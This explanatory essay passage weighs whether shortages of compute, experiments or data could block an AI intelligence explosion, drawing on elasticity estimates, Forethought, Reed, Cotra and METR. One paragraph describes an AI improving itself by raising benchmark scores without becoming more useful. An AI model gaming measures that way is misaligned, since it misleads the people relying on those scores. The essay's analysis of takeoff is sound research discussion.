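When σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. That ceiling is twice the original effort when σ is 0.5 and 16 times when σ is 0.8. A 16-fold increase is enough for a large burst of progress before the shortage of machines stops progress from accelerating further.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects self-improvement on a fixed stock of computers. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires a returns ratio above 1, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1, and labour and compute matter equally, the ratio must be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu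 find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and for each 1% fall in its relative price, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. This puts σ at 2.58, so labour and compute would replace each other easily, and a shortage of machines would not prevent an explosion.

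A second version of the model gave the opposite result. In this version, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. Those AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

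The two versions give different results because they rest on different interpretations of the same spending. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computers rather than people. If computing power is what matters, they bought more of something that was getting cheaper, which suggests it could replace people. If large experiments are what matters, they kept paying for something that was getting more expensive, which suggests people could not replace it.

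Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide the matter. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

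### Smaller experiments and better choices

A company short of computing power can test ideas on small models. If a result at a thousandth of full size reliably holds at full size, the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Human researchers already do this, so it speeds up a takeoff only if AI gets better at predicting how large models will behave from tests on small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed saving of any size makes no difference to whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

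Choosing better experiments helps more directly. If one idea in 20 works and AI can raise this to one in five, the same computers produce four times as many successes. Sherburn's test of experiment design is some evidence that AI can do this. But once every experiment succeeds, better choices cannot raise the success rate further, and AI would have to find ideas that bring larger gains.

Some improvements show their value only in large models, so small experiments can't reveal it, however well chosen. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress in algorithms might be half as fast if companies stopped increasing their training compute. That would halve the returns ratio. A drop from 1.6 to 0.8, for example, would make the loop fade instead of accelerate. Forethought is otherwise fairly optimistic about the loop, but thinks this effect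 could very plausibly block an explosion that relies on software alone.

A shortage of chips can also reduce AI's contribution long before stopping it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI must have helped Anthropic's researchers to double the company's overall pace. Training compute did not grow any faster, so software would have had to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that would take four to nine times as much labour, the square of the software speedup. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

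By the same rule, software progress at ten times the old pace would take 100 times the labour. OpenAI's chips could run enough AI workers to make this conceivable, but the extra labour needed keeps rising. If σ turned out to be well below 1, a tenfold speedup would take far more labour and might be impossible. The 49% chance of an explosion given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not include this risk, because Tadepalli left experiments out of his model.

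### Data that nobody has collected

A shortage of data could slow research, just as a shortage of machines could. Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing data because they learn more from each example. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) says that a person needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, which is far less than self-driving cars have needed. So a much more efficient way of learning is possible, and the article reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought expects automated research to find one fairly quickly. AI can also make its own training data when answers are easy to check. For example, it can write many mathematical problems, solve them, and keep only the solutions that pass the check.

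Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies in the same article that much of the necessary data does not exist. People learn to run a huge computing cluster or make advanced chips by doing it, and they never write down most of what they know. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed thinks an AI company would need months of recordings just to begin, its first attempt would fail, and learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years.

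*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, May 2026) argues that the internet contains billions of lines of actual code for programming, but only descriptions and advice for most other jobs. Training on those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. An algorithm that learns a thousand times as much from each example gains nothing if there are no examples. Simulations do not solve the problem, in Reed's view, because an AI cannot tell whether a simulation is accurate without checking it against the real thing. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, does not exist until somebody offers them a product.

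Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre could keep raising its scores without becoming more useful outside it. His example is a well-known programming benchmark, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept.

Forethought answered part of this argument in September by distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning method can train a network to master either chess or Go, but a network trained on chess is useless at Go. If automated research finds a method that learns as efficiently as people do, the AI could gather the data it needs for most jobs within months. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could recognise such a method without a wide range of real problems to test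 it on. They would at least have the AI company itself to learn from, but its work is a narrow sample of the world's work.

Forethought accepts that data would slow the loop in two ways. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, and once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples itself. AI also learned today's techniques from millions of explanations and programs. New techniques will arrive without that material, so AI may understand them less well.

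Forethought argues that neither effect would stop progress from accelerating if it slowed every step by about the same factor. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later one takes 25% less time than the one before, so that all the steps together take four years. If a lack of data makes each step 50% longer, they take six years in total, but each is still shorter than the last. If the factor instead grew by a third at each step, the steps would stop getting shorter, and Forethought has no data to rule this out.

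This reply is convincing for AI research that has quick and reliable tests. It is weaker for skills that people can judge only by real-world results, since no algorithm can finish a one-year drug trial in a day. So Reed's argument counts more against a rapid rise to superintelligence, which requires ability in nearly every field, than against rapid progress in AI research.

### How short a takeoff could be

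METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in algorithms, data, and the compute for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks "changed several times" as it received more detailed information, according to the Indian Express. The finding is good evidence that progress will continue through most of 2027. But Anthropic keeps buying more computers, so the finding is weak evidence about how far AI could go if the number of researchers grew much faster than the number of chips.

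AI built like today's looks very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence within hours or days. Only scaffold changes and short fine-tuning runs fit into that time, and their gains soon run out. Byrnes thinks a still undiscovered algorithm might need only a single gaming chip, in which case the limits on training and experiments would not hold it back.

A takeoff of about a year is much harder to rule out. If each round takes three months, a company can complete four in a year, and software would become a thousand times as efficient if each round multiplied its efficiency by 5.6. That is a little over six times as fast as the tripling every year that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. The same gain over two years would be about three times as fast as they assumed, not far beyond the two- to threefold speed-up that Cotra inferred for Anthropic. A thousandfold gain might not be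 enough for superintelligence, but at these rates training time alone does not prevent a very rapid rise.

The last part of a takeoff could be faster than the rest if better software eventually shortened training from months to days. Most of the change in a takeoff lasting a year or two could therefore happen within a few weeks. But if large experiments turn out to be indispensable, AI researchers would have to wait for new chips and the factories to make them, and the takeoff would take several years or more.
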